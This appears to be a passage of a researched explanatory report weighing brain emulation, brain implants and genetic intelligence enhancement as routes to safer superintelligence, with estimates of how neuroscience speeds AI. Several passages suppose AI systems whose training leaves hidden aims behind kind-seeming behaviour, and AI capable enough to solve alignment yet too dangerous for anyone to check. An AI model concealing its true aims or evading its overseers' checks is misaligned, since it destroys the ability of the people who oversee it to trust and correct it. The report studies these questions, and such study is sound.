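A rough example shows how little a faster connection might add. Suppose a programmer spends a tenth of her working day typing or dictating, and the rest reading, thinking and waiting. An implant that made her output instantaneous would save a tenth of her time, making her about 11% faster. An AI that did most of the thinking would save her far more time, and she could use it through a keyboard.

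The best argument for merging the brain with a computer is that the brain's two halves, connected by about 200 million nerve fibres, already work as one mind. A sufficiently dense implant might join a computer to the brain in the same way, without the need for deliberate messages between them. This is possible in principle, but the implant would have to exchange signals with millions of neurons in both directions, and the brain would have to learn to use the connection, as a child's brain learns to use its own over many years. Neuralink's implant has only 1,024 electrodes.

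A close connection between brain and machine would also make it harder to tell who was deciding. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models a person who must consent to what the combined system does. In the model, information can't flow between brain and machine faster than the brain can handle, so the person's ability to give real consent stops growing however powerful the machine becomes. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that valid consent has to happen in the brain, and Kitamura has no data to test it. He suggests adding lab-grown brain tissue to raise the limit, but nobody has shown that this would make a person more intelligent.

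### Which methods could reach superintelligence?

Ordinary embryo selection could not produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive, because even the gain of 11.5 IQ points that Shulman and Bostrom estimated would leave the typical selected child well within the normal range. Of the methods discussed here, only iterated selection and extensive gene editing might produce such people. Bostrom thought that genetic technologies might eventually make the average person more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

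| Method | Plausible gain | Earliest effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten embryos | 3–6 IQ points | 2050s |
| Best of 100 embryos, with eggs from stem cells | About 10 points | 2060s |
| Iterated selection | Perhaps tens of points | Mid-2060s |
| Editing many genes | Unknown until researchers find the causal variants | 2060s or later |
| Implants in healthy people | Little or none shown so far | No reliable estimate |

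The dates for the middle three rows assume that the necessary techniques are ready by the late 2030s, which is optimistic.

Someone with an IQ far above the human record might not count as a superintelligence, because she would have to excel in almost every field. One reader argues in the discussion below *SRG 4* that such a person would still have limited time and memory, so she might master any one subject better than its leading experts but could not study every subject. A large organisation of such people would come closer, as a collective superintelligence, but its members would all have to be born, educated and persuaded to work together.

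An implant could make a person part of a superintelligent system if it connected them to a superintelligent AI. The AI would supply nearly all of the system's intelligence, and someone would have to build it first.

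## Does brain research speed up AI?

Brain research probably speeds up AI only a little at present, because recent neuroscience contributed almost nothing to the leading AI systems of 2026. The research most likely to change this is the search for the brain's update rules. AI developers might be able to use those rules long before anyone could emulate a person.

### The worry about neuromorphic AI

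In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether people who wanted a safe route to superintelligence should promote brain emulation. He worried that this might lead to neuromorphic AI instead, meaning AI based on principles found in brains but not copied from any particular brain. A developer who knew how the cortex forms concepts could implement the method in software without scanning a brain. Emulation researchers would probably discover some of these methods before they could emulate a brain, so neuromorphic AI could arrive first.

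Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's mechanisms, might be more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. An accurate emulation would start with a person's motives, and designers who thoroughly understood their AI might be able to specify its aims. Developers of neuromorphic AI could build a powerful system from brain mechanisms they only partly understood. They might leave out whatever makes people care about one another, since the system could be useful without it.

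### Could emulation research do more harm than good?

Some critics go further and argue that emulation research is harmful on balance, even if a finished emulation would be very good for humanity. The argument has four steps:

1. Some features of a brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will have partial emulations long before a whole one.
2. If these partial emulations are any good, they will reproduce some of what makes human brains powerful.
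3. AI companies are better placed than emulation researchers to exploit such results, which spread through papers, departing staff and the mere knowledge that something works.
4. An emulated person is trustworthy only if the copy includes nearly everything that matters to human character, and a system becomes useful well before that.

On this view, a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would help AI developers without producing anyone who could make AI safer. If a project has a 5% chance of finishing and its partial results do harm either way, the benefit of a finished emulation would have to be at least 20 times that harm to justify the project.

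Researchers could build a brain emulation sooner by training software to fill the gaps in their data, but the emulation would be less human. It might match the original person for 30 seconds, then drift over hours or days as its artificial learning rules changed it. Researchers could also leave out the learning rules, which would keep the most dangerous knowledge from spreading, but an emulation that could not learn might be no more useful than a language model. Secrecy might also help contain that knowledge, though a project lasting many years and employing thousands of people would probably leak.

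The third step is the most doubtful. Brain mechanisms may not fit easily into existing AI systems, and AI companies may already have something better. Supporters of the argument can reply that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far because neuroscience has made limited progress. That is plausible, but it also makes the past record weak evidence for or against the argument. Supporters also accept that if AI developers had already worked out the brain's main algorithms, emulation research would have little left to teach them.

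### What AI has taken from neuroscience

Neuroscience's largest contributions to AI are old. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons in the 1940s and 1950s. Studies of the visual cortex in cats inspired convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image. Even these networks differ from biology, because they use identical connection strengths at every position in the image, and brains have no known way of keeping distant synapses identical.

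Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, is a weaker example of brain research speeding up AI than people often suppose. One of its central methods, temporal-difference learning, improves a prediction by comparing it with a slightly later one. Richard Sutton published it in 1988, drawing on animal psychology and the mathematics of planning. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as the method would predict, so in this case neuroscientists gained a theory from AI.

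Of 20 major innovations in deep learning between 1958 and 2022, only neural networks and convolution clearly came from neuroscience. Another five, including temporal-difference learning and attention, have some connection to it but might well have appeared anyway. The other 13, including backpropagation, the transformer architecture behind large language models, and training on human feedback, have no clear connection to it. Someone else might choose a different 20, but it would be hard to find one after 1989 that drew heavily on neuroscience.

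Brain mapping has also given AI developers some useful software. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes TensorStore, which engineers wrote to handle huge connectomics datasets and which AI developers now use widely. Its usefulness to AI doesn't depend on understanding the brain, and any field with enormous datasets might have produced something similar.

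### How much sooner would AI arrive?

A rough estimate from 2026 is that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The calculation is

*acceleration* = *F* × *I* / *S*,

where *F* is the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, *I* is the investment, and *S* is the world's annual spending on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to AI. With *S* at $1.4 billion, $100 million buys 0.07 years' worth of this research. If *F* is 3%, the acceleration is 0.002 years, or about 0.8 days. The date when AI would otherwise arrive drops out. If it is further off, neuroscience has longer to contribute, but the $100 million is a smaller share of the total spent.

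The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last two rows replace the formula with a small chance of a major discovery.

| Assumption | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.8 days |
| Neuroscience provides 1% of AI progress | 0.3 days |
| Neuroscience provides 10% of AI progress | 2.6 days |
| Relevant research costs $4 billion a year | 0.3 days |
| Relevant research costs $0.5 billion a year | 2.2 days |
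| The investment is $10 billion | 78 days |
| 1% chance of a discovery worth two years | 7 days |
| 5% chance of a discovery worth five years | 91 days |

The weakest assumption is that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. An emulation project eventually has to reproduce the way a brain learns, which most neuroscientists aren't trying to do. If its results were unusually useful to AI developers, the formula would understate the effect, perhaps by a lot. No good evidence supports the probabilities in the last two rows, but they show how easily the estimate can grow from about a day to weeks or months.

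Emulating a person would cost billions of dollars, so the $10 billion row is a better guide to how much the whole route might speed up AI. The 3% is also a guess, and zero would fit the record of the past five years about as well.

### Byrnes's case for mapping brains

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares the worry about neuromorphic AI but thinks brain mapping would help. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he divides the brain into two broad systems. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives such as hunger and, he thinks, the social instincts behind compassion.

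Byrnes wants scientists to understand the brain's drives before its learning algorithms. If they understand the algorithms first, developers could build very capable AI without knowing how to make it care about people. He thinks neuroscience is heading the wrong way, because most researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning system.

A connectome might correct this, especially one that covers the hypothalamus and brainstem. These regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits, most of which nobody has worked out. A map of them would be even more informative if it also showed which cells release and detect neuropeptides. A map of the cortex would be much less informative, because it mostly records what one animal has learned. Like the final settings of a trained AI network, it reveals little about how that learning happened. Scientists have also already studied the cortex's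 general structure in great detail.

This is a good argument for connectomics but a much weaker one for emulation research as a whole. Emulating a person requires the cortex's update rules, which Byrnes hopes nobody will discover soon. He also expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build brain-like AI first. He hopes that having connectomes finished in advance would shorten the time between brain-like AI and emulation.

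### Does a fly's wiring make better AI?

Byrnes assumes that AI developers would gain little from the wiring itself. Several groups have tested a similar assumption by using a fruit fly's connectome as the design for an artificial network. These tests are imperfect because much of a fly's wiring is innate.

In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a neural network from the connectome of a fruit fly larva, keeping its connection strengths fixed and training only the input and output layers. The network recognised 98% of handwritten digits, compared with 97% for a network with random fixed connections in the middle. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, it scored 58% and the random network scored 52%, while ordinary image networks score above 95%.

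Yu and colleagues also combined the fly connectome with a trained image-processing network to solve chess puzzles. The combined system beat a transformer of the same size. When they added a program that searched six moves ahead, it solved 92% of the puzzles and beat a much larger transformer. They did not compare the connectome with shuffled wiring in any of these tests, so the fly's particular connections may have contributed little. Their stated long-term goal is to use connectomes to build more capable AI, which is what Bostrom was worried about.

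Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) provide better evidence in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. Their network had one trainable number for each of 25.6 million connections in the male fly's nervous system. For comparison, they scrambled the wiring by repeatedly swapping the ends of pairs of connections, so that A→B and C→D became A→D and C→B. Each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections.

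The researchers trained the networks to add whole numbers with sums up to 100, then tested them on additions they had not seen. Networks with the real wiring averaged 93% correct, compared with 68% for those with scrambled wiring. In a second task, the networks had to match descriptions in a 100-word language to the order of two simulated sensations in a fly's legs. Networks with the real wiring scored 62% and those with scrambled wiring 44%; guessing would give 17%. In a larger comparison using one arrangement of inputs and outputs, the real wiring scored 71%, while the best of 20 scrambled versions scored 59%.

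The advantage is large, but it may come from a simple property of the wiring, its many two-way connections. About 30% of the real connections run between neurons that also connect in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after scrambling. An engineer could add two-way connections to an ordinary network without a map of a fly's wiring. Cho and colleagues suggest testing scrambled networks that keep the same share of two-way connections.

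Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that a similar advantage for real wiring almost vanished when both networks started from the same random settings. The study used the fly vision model built by Lappalainen and colleagues. When both networks started from settings already trained on the real wiring, the real wiring had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for random wiring.

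This is weaker evidence against the connectome than it sounds. Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, so he would have missed any advantage that emerged later. He also tried a version that kept each neuron's number of connections, as Cho and colleagues did, but he made so few swaps that roughly 70% of the original connections must have survived, compared with less than 1% in their version.

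The settings that engineers choose can matter as much as the wiring they start with. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain. When each network used its own best settings, the one with the real output wiring scored 0.09 higher than the one with shuffled wiring, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower. When the balance of active cells matched what imaging suggests, the model with real wiring could not learn at all, which probably reflects a flaw in the model, since real flies can learn.

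Some useful findings about flies survived every test. Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improved learning, and the wiring of the fly's internal compass was necessary for it to hold a direction. The most relevant comparison for AI is one in which each network uses its own best settings, because engineers aren't limited to what is realistic for an insect. Cho and colleagues used the same training settings for every network, so better settings might narrow the gap they found.

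The choice of control can also change the result. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports a case in which the outcome depended on how the randomised networks treated the connections to the senses and muscles. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that the fly's wiring did best on visual tasks among networks that were similarly economical with wiring. Brains have to save space and energy on long connections, but computers have different constraints, so a design that works well for a fly may not be the best one for a data centre.

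Real connectomes probably do contain useful structure that simple scrambling destroys. But the experiments are far too small to suggest that a fly's wiring would improve a frontier AI system. This supports Byrnes's view that maps alone do little for AI capability, at least so far.

### Neuroscience for alignment

The other half of Byrnes's argument, that maps of the brain's drives would help alignment, has led to a specific proposal. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, so comparing their brains with the others might reveal which circuits make mammals sociable.

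Some proponents of brain mapping argue that current training rewards an AI system for how it behaves and may leave its underlying aims unchanged, as with a sociopath who has learned to seem kind. Evolution has given mammals several overlapping reward systems that keep one another in check, and AI designers might learn from these. After mapping a brain, scientists would still have to find the relevant circuits, work out what they compute, and translate that into a way of training AI. A vole's bonding, for example, depends on smell, touch and hormones, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a system that reads text.

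The budget is also very optimistic. At $30 million per brain, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost about 43 cents each, over 200 times less than the roughly $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish work. Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which started it, so both have a professional interest in the methods they recommend. They know the technology well, but a funder should get an independent estimate.

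The project would help with more than alignment. Marblestone and Payne also promise wiring templates for energy-efficient computer chips and plan to discuss other brain-inspired technology in the final year. Because the data would be open, people trying to make AI more powerful could use it as well as those trying to make it safer.

Both of them had earlier contributed to a wider research programme. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer:

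| Proposal | Intended benefit |
|---|---|
| Copy features of the brain's sensory systems | AI that copes better with unfamiliar or misleading inputs |
| Train models of brain activity and behaviour, then give them virtual bodies | A simulation of safe human-like behaviour |
| Build detailed models from connectomes and recordings | A simulation of the mind's safety-relevant properties |
| Scale up models of human reasoning | Human-like AI that people can check more easily |
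| Train existing AI on brain data | AI that represents the world more as people do |
| Repeat the stages of brain evolution in training | Built-in limits on harmful behaviour |
| Infer what the brain rewards | Better goals for AI |
| Study AI with neuroscientists' methods | A clearer view of what happens inside AI systems |

Mineault and colleagues prefer proposals that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. The last proposal fits this best, because it applies to existing AI systems and doesn't require a new kind of AI. Scaling up models of human reasoning is riskier, since a better model of reasoning could itself be a more capable AI. They think detailed brain simulations are probably many years away and would use computers very inefficiently.

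They also acknowledge that people are a questionable model for safe AI, given our wars and prejudices. They would copy selected abilities, such as cooperation and reliable perception, rather than a whole mind. That avoids some human faults but gives up the main safety advantage of an emulation, which is that it has a complete set of familiar motives.

The clearest follow-ups to the programme are further plans. Two of its contributors, Niccolò Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov, later co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, and Marblestone and Payne wrote the proposal to map five brains. Nobody has yet shown that a connectome has made a frontier AI system safer.

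### Does Bostrom's concern still hold?

Bostrom was probably right that emulation research would yield brain mechanisms that AI developers could use before it yielded an emulated person. In 2014 it was easier to imagine that developers would need those mechanisms, but they have since made rapid progress with transformers, more data and more computing power. If these methods produce advanced AI within a decade or so, brain research will have had little time to change the outcome.

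The concern would become much more serious if current methods stalled. Byrnes expected in 2023 that language models would level off before they transformed the world. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, in 2025, he discussed why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to human-level AI. Progress since 2023 makes an early plateau look less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. A plateau would give AI companies a strong reason to look for whatever brains do better, such as learning from much less data.

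Investors are already backing such a search. Flourish, a start-up building brain-inspired AI, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Jeff Bezos contributing about a fifth of the money, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish mainly promises AI that uses far less power. Even if its systems were no more capable than others, cheaper AI would let developers run more of it. The fund Catalio, another investor, employs one of Yu's co-authors on the larval fly network.

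A company like this also weakens the case against publicly funded emulation research, because it may find the same mechanisms anyway. The case still has some force, since an emulation project could make the mechanisms easier to find. The risk varies greatly by type of research. Faster microscopes and maps of the hypothalamus seem unlikely to advance AI much, and the maps might help with alignment. The cortex's update rules are the most likely to be useful to AI companies, so a cautious emulation project would study them last.

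## Would emulated or enhanced humans make superintelligence safer?

Emulated or enhanced humans might make superintelligence safer, but probably only if governments first halted the development of advanced AI. Otherwise, superintelligent AI would probably arrive before either could help. Emulation would require a halt of at least a year, and perhaps decades. Genetically enhanced researchers could not start work until roughly 20 to 35 years into a halt.

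### The case for emulation

Alignment is hard partly because nobody can write down everything people value, and partly because nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably act on those values. Emulation might avoid both problems, because a faithful copy of a decent person would care about the same things she did, including things she had never put into words.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, considers three ways to use this:

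- Labour: developers copy trusted people, who then do safety research or oversee AI systems.
- Superintelligence: engineers gradually raise an emulation's intelligence and hope that it keeps its human values.
- Reference: researchers study an emulation to learn what people value, or what they would value after long reflection.

The memo casts doubt on all three. Emulated labour would need a great deal of hardware. The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of these could run either about 20 emulations or 25,000 to 50,000 copies of a leading AI model. Even at five times human speed, the emulations would do the work of only 100 people, and an organisation that needed 100 trustworthy people could hire them for far less.

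One advantage of emulations over those employees is that an organisation could test one person very thoroughly and then put copies of her in every sensitive post. This might be worth a high price for a few jobs, such as approving what a powerful AI system may do, though living people with good AI tools could do most of that checking.

An emulation would be less useful as a reference for human values. Language models have already learned a great deal about what people value from their writing, and researchers can interview people without subjecting them to a fatal brain scan. A more accurate account of human values also wouldn't make an AI system pursue them.

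Turning an emulated person into a superintelligence is the most ambitious use of brain emulation, and the only one that might replace AI alignment altogether. It depends on the person's character surviving very large changes to her mind.

### The case for enhancement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, would rather improve living people. They explain why in If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book. They think that alignment is solvable but too hard for present researchers, so they propose this order:

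1. Governments shut down frontier AI development.
2. Scientists find ways to make some people one or two steps more intelligent than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.
3. Many of these people work on alignment for years or decades.
4. Humanity builds superintelligence only once they have solved it.

AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI intelligent enough to solve the problem would also be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its answer. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. In most sciences, people can recover from such mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that more intelligent researchers would notice when they were fooling themselves,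 and would expect a solution to work only when it really would.

They also think enhanced humans would be much easier to trust than AI, because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions. They concede that such a group might try to seize power, so they propose choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution. They describe enhancement as one promising option among several, and say it can't run alongside AI development.

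In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement at the Berkeley Genomics Project, argues more broadly that good outcomes usually take more understanding than bad ones, as surgery takes more understanding than stabbing. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.) Extra intelligence should therefore help people who want to make AI safe more than people who would build it recklessly. He also expects that brilliant AI researchers would see the danger in their own work more easily, and that their warnings would be harder to dismiss.

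Another of his arguments is a "reversal test". Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce existential risk. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. The test is a reasonable starting point, but laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so the present level may be safer than the test suggests.

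*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the average. That is an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Even iterated embryo selection might add only tens of IQ points, so the known methods may not be enough.

### Would enhanced people work on safety?

More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen takes this risk seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists ways his own project could do harm. People trying to make AI more capable can test ideas on existing systems, divide the work among large teams and combine their results. Alignment researchers often have to understand one problem before they can start on the next, and they can't yet experiment on a superintelligence. Capability research also pays better. If enhancement mainly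 produced people who were clever but not exceptional, it could help capability research more than alignment.

A reader of the post offered some evidence for this worry. He estimated that 1 million to 11 million people have an IQ above 145, depending on what he assumed about average scores in different countries, and said that almost none of them work on existential risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he still expected enhancement to be very valuable, and that the objection made it more important to influence other traits, for example through good parenting.

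The objection is strong if AI development continues. A halt would weaken it, because the best-paid jobs in capability research would disappear. But some of that research needs only ideas and an ordinary computer, so enhanced people might still do it during a halt.

### Bostrom's two transitions

Even if emulations were fairly safe, someone would probably go on to build superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a world that developed emulations first would have to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and another to AI, while a world that went straight to AI would face only the second.

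Let *a* be the existential risk from going straight to AI, *e* the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *b* the later risk from AI once emulations exist. Putting emulations first is safer only if

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *a*.

The table assumes, purely as an illustration, that having emulations would halve the risk from AI.

| Risk from going straight to AI | Risk from AI after emulations | Emulations must be less risky than |
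|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone should therefore accept a very risky emulation project, while someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept only a nearly safe one. Developing emulation before AI similarly looked attractive to Bostrom only if one was quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to handle AI. He thought emulations would probably reduce the danger from AI, but that their own dangers made the net effect on overall risk very unclear.

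He had several reasons to expect some benefit. People know the strengths and weaknesses of human minds much better than those of AI. Emulations would be more likely than AI to have recognisably human motives. Fast, numerous emulations would also narrow the gap between an AI and the minds trying to control it.

In his most striking example, a project leads its rivals by six months. If its emulations were patient, cared about safety and ran 100,000 times as fast as a brain, they could spend 50,000 subjective years on the control problem before anyone caught up. At five times human speed, about the most that existing chips might allow, they would have two and a half years. Much of the benefit in this example therefore depends on hardware that nobody has built.

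Bostrom gave several arguments against emulation. Knowing what a person can do now doesn't tell us how she would respond to changes meant to make her more intelligent. People can also be selfish and cruel, and a kind person might behave differently if she had a chance to rule the world. Finally, the research might lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation.

### Would a copy stay trustworthy?

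An emulation could go wrong even if the original person was admirable. According to the memo, slightly inaccurate update rules might affect an emulation as long-term drug use affects a person, leaving it recognisable but with altered moods, learning and personality. The comparison is plausible, since common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and a small variation in one gene, *COMT*, measurably affects how people think. An inaccurate model might also reach states that no living brain could.

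Testers would quickly notice if an emulation seemed drunk or insane, but a slow change in her judgement would be much harder to detect. They would have to run her for months or years, at a cost of at least $70 million for each year of her experience, and they could not compare her with the original because the scan would have killed her. Old letters and friends' memories would help, but they would not show how the original would have changed had she lived.

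Her situation might also change her. She would wake up without a biological body, knowing that other people could pause, copy or delete her. If she ran faster than a biological brain, conversations with living friends would feel painfully slow. *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* raises the concern that nobody knows how a human mind would react to something so strange. Tests on animals would reveal little about how a person would cope, though a realistic virtual body and the company of other emulations might help.

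Power is a harder problem, because we know only how someone with a good record behaved when others could stop her. With superhuman abilities and thousands of subjective years in which to act, she would also have many chances to make a catastrophic mistake. Adding copies of her would be a poor safeguard, since they would share her blind spots. A team of emulations of different people would be safer.

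Shulman's proposal to reset copies to a tested state would limit gradual changes in character, but it would also erase what they had learned. That loss might be acceptable for an overseer who makes short, separate decisions, but a researcher working on alignment for years would have to catch up from her notes after each reset.

An unmodified emulation of a carefully chosen person would still probably be safer than an equally capable AI system whose aims nobody knew. This advantage would shrink with every error in the copy and every attempt to make the emulation more intelligent.

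### Is a human mind easier to inspect than an AI system?

According to the memo, a language model is easier to inspect than an emulation because researchers can see more of what happens inside it and developers have put much more work into designing and testing it. The first reason is doubtful, because an emulation would also run on computers, so engineers could record every spike, change one synapse and replay the same moment. In principle, they could see as much of the emulation as of the language model.

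Understanding what they saw would be difficult in both cases. An emulation would have over 100 trillion synapses, and neuroscientists only partly understand the brain it copies. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as inscrutable too, because developers train them instead of designing their inner workings. But AI developers can redesign a system to make it easier to understand. Engineers could not simplify an emulation in the same way without making it a less faithful copy.

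People have long experience of judging one another from the outside. They know how anger, flattery and exhaustion affect judgement, and they can ask an emulation about her reasons and compare her answers with her past behaviour. This experience would help with an ordinary emulation, though skilled liars regularly fool people, but it would help much less with an edited emulation whose abilities no human has had. A human mind is therefore probably easier to predict than an artificial one, though its inner workings are no easier to interpret.

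### Could either route arrive in time?

Emulation is probably a few decades away without AGI's help, and would take at least about a year with it. AI developers would have to stop improving their systems during that year, even though those systems would be cheaper and more capable than the emulations they were waiting for.

Enhancement would take longer. Benson-Tilsen mainly promotes reprogenetics, which uses biotechnology to let parents make genetic choices for their future children. Responding in *FAQ* to the objection that AGI is coming too soon, he concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he also sees a substantial chance that AGI is many decades away, and thinks funders have paid too little attention to that possibility.

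In the discussion below *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he estimated that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. The children would need another 15 to 25 years to become researchers, for a total of 20 to 35 years. Legal obstacles and safety checks could easily add more. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but no method has yet made healthy people much more intelligent.

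Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement could help even if nobody agrees to a halt. He wrote on the Manifund fundraising page *Human intelligence amplification Berkeley Genomics Project* that ten geniuses in a basement could at least in principle solve alignment, whereas persuading the world to stop AI research would involve huge numbers of people. This assumes that AGI is hard enough to build that the geniuses have time to grow up, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to rely on.

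### How much would faster emulation be worth?

The LessWrong memo includes a calculation of what spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would achieve. It assumes that AGI arrives, governments halt further AI development, and AI systems then help to build emulations in *T* months. The money makes the emulations arrive Δ months sooner. This matters only if the halt would collapse during those Δ months. If it collapses earlier, the emulations come too late even with the money, and if it lasts longer, they arrive in time even without it.

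Suppose that the halt has a constant risk *h* of collapsing each month. The chance that the extra speed makes the difference is

*V* = e<sup>−*hT*</sup> × (1 − e<sup>−*h*Δ</sup>).

The part before the multiplication sign is the chance that the halt lasts *T* months. The part in brackets is the chance that it then collapses within the next Δ months. The memo uses *T* = 12 and Δ = 0.3, so the $100 million saves about nine days.

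| Average length of the halt | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 0.1% |

The benefit is greatest when the halt lasts, on average, as long as the emulations take to build. *V* is then approximately Δ / (e × *T*), or 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

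The author then guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety, and a 10% chance of a halt if they would be. If both are true, having emulations before the halt collapses lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything together gives

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003.

The $100 million would therefore have about a three-in-a-million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. The next table varies the chance of a halt and keeps the other guesses the same.

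| Chance of a halt | With *V* = 0.3% | With *V* = 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| 10% | 3 in a million | 9 in a million |
| 50% | 15 in a million | 45 in a million |
| 100% | 30 in a million | 90 in a million |

The memo concludes that $100 million is probably not worth spending, but that $10 million might be, because it would do about five times as much good per dollar. If the chance of a halt were 50% instead of 10%, the $100 million would do as much good per dollar as the $10 million does at 10%. So the conclusion depends heavily on the chance of a halt, a political guess for which the memo gives almost no evidence.

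The 12-month figure matters just as much. Governments might halt AI before anyone built AGI, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Human researchers would then have to do most of the work, and emulation might take 30 years. Early research would also be more valuable because no AGI would later redo it. If an investment saved two years out of 30 and the halt lasted 20 years on average, *V* would be 2.1%, about 18 times the figure for a 20-year halt in the first table. Two years is only an illustration, and $100 million might not save that much time. But the memo's very low estimate applies only to a halt that begins after AGI.

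### Is a long halt achievable?

People who want a long halt would reject the 10%, since the chance of a halt depends partly on what people do to bring it about. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised March 2025) argues that humanity can still choose not to build AGI and superintelligence, and discusses how to prevent their development. *The Problem* calls for nobody to build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed an international agreement in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

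The best practical argument for a halt is that the largest AI projects are hard to hide. They need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find and monitor their data centres. Theoretical research is much harder to police. Over several decades, researchers might learn how to build AGI with far less hardware, and a halt would then become harder to enforce each year. The memo's formula assumes a constant risk of collapse, which is therefore probably too optimistic for a long halt.

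This is a bigger problem for enhancement than for emulation after AGI. If a halt had a constant 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 54% chance of lasting 20 years and a 34% chance of lasting 35. The enhanced researchers would then need more time to solve alignment. They might help keep the halt in place, but only after they had grown up.

Supporters of a halt also disagree about emulation. Some would fund it as a safer alternative to AI. Others want to delay AGI as long as possible and oppose any neuroscience that might reveal how human intelligence works. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this second position.

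### What advocates and funders did in 2026

Advocates of enhancement spent much of 2026 looking for money and scientists. On 1 March, Benson-Tilsen asked the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to put more resources into enhancement. In his post, *New cause area*, he argued that the subject had received very little discussion on the movement's forum.

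Comments on *New cause area* were mixed. One reader argued that enhanced children would grow up too late, and that it would be better to align AI first and then use it to develop enhancement safely. The same reader feared "unaligned" superintelligent humans and suggested that charities offer free enhancement only to people who also accept moral improvements, such as greater empathy. The reader admitted that people would disagree about what counts as an improvement. Another reader replied that the forum had already discussed the subject many times, often with great controversy, and asked Benson-Tilsen to take more care over its association with eugenics.

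At the end of April he invited scientists who needed funding to contact him, in a post about *SFF's HSEE grant round*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports work on humanity's long-term survival. He was interested in projects on chromosome engineering, cell engineering, the statistics of genetic prediction, ethics and policy. Supporters also organised a Reproductive Frontiers Summit in Berkeley for 16 to 18 June.

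Yudkowsky and Soares use the If Anyone Builds It website to look for biotechnology experts and offer to introduce them to funders and policymakers. They say they are not experts in the biology and are very uncertain whether enhancement would work. They ask people who dislike the idea to support a halt anyway, and to argue about enhancement once the immediate danger from AI has passed.

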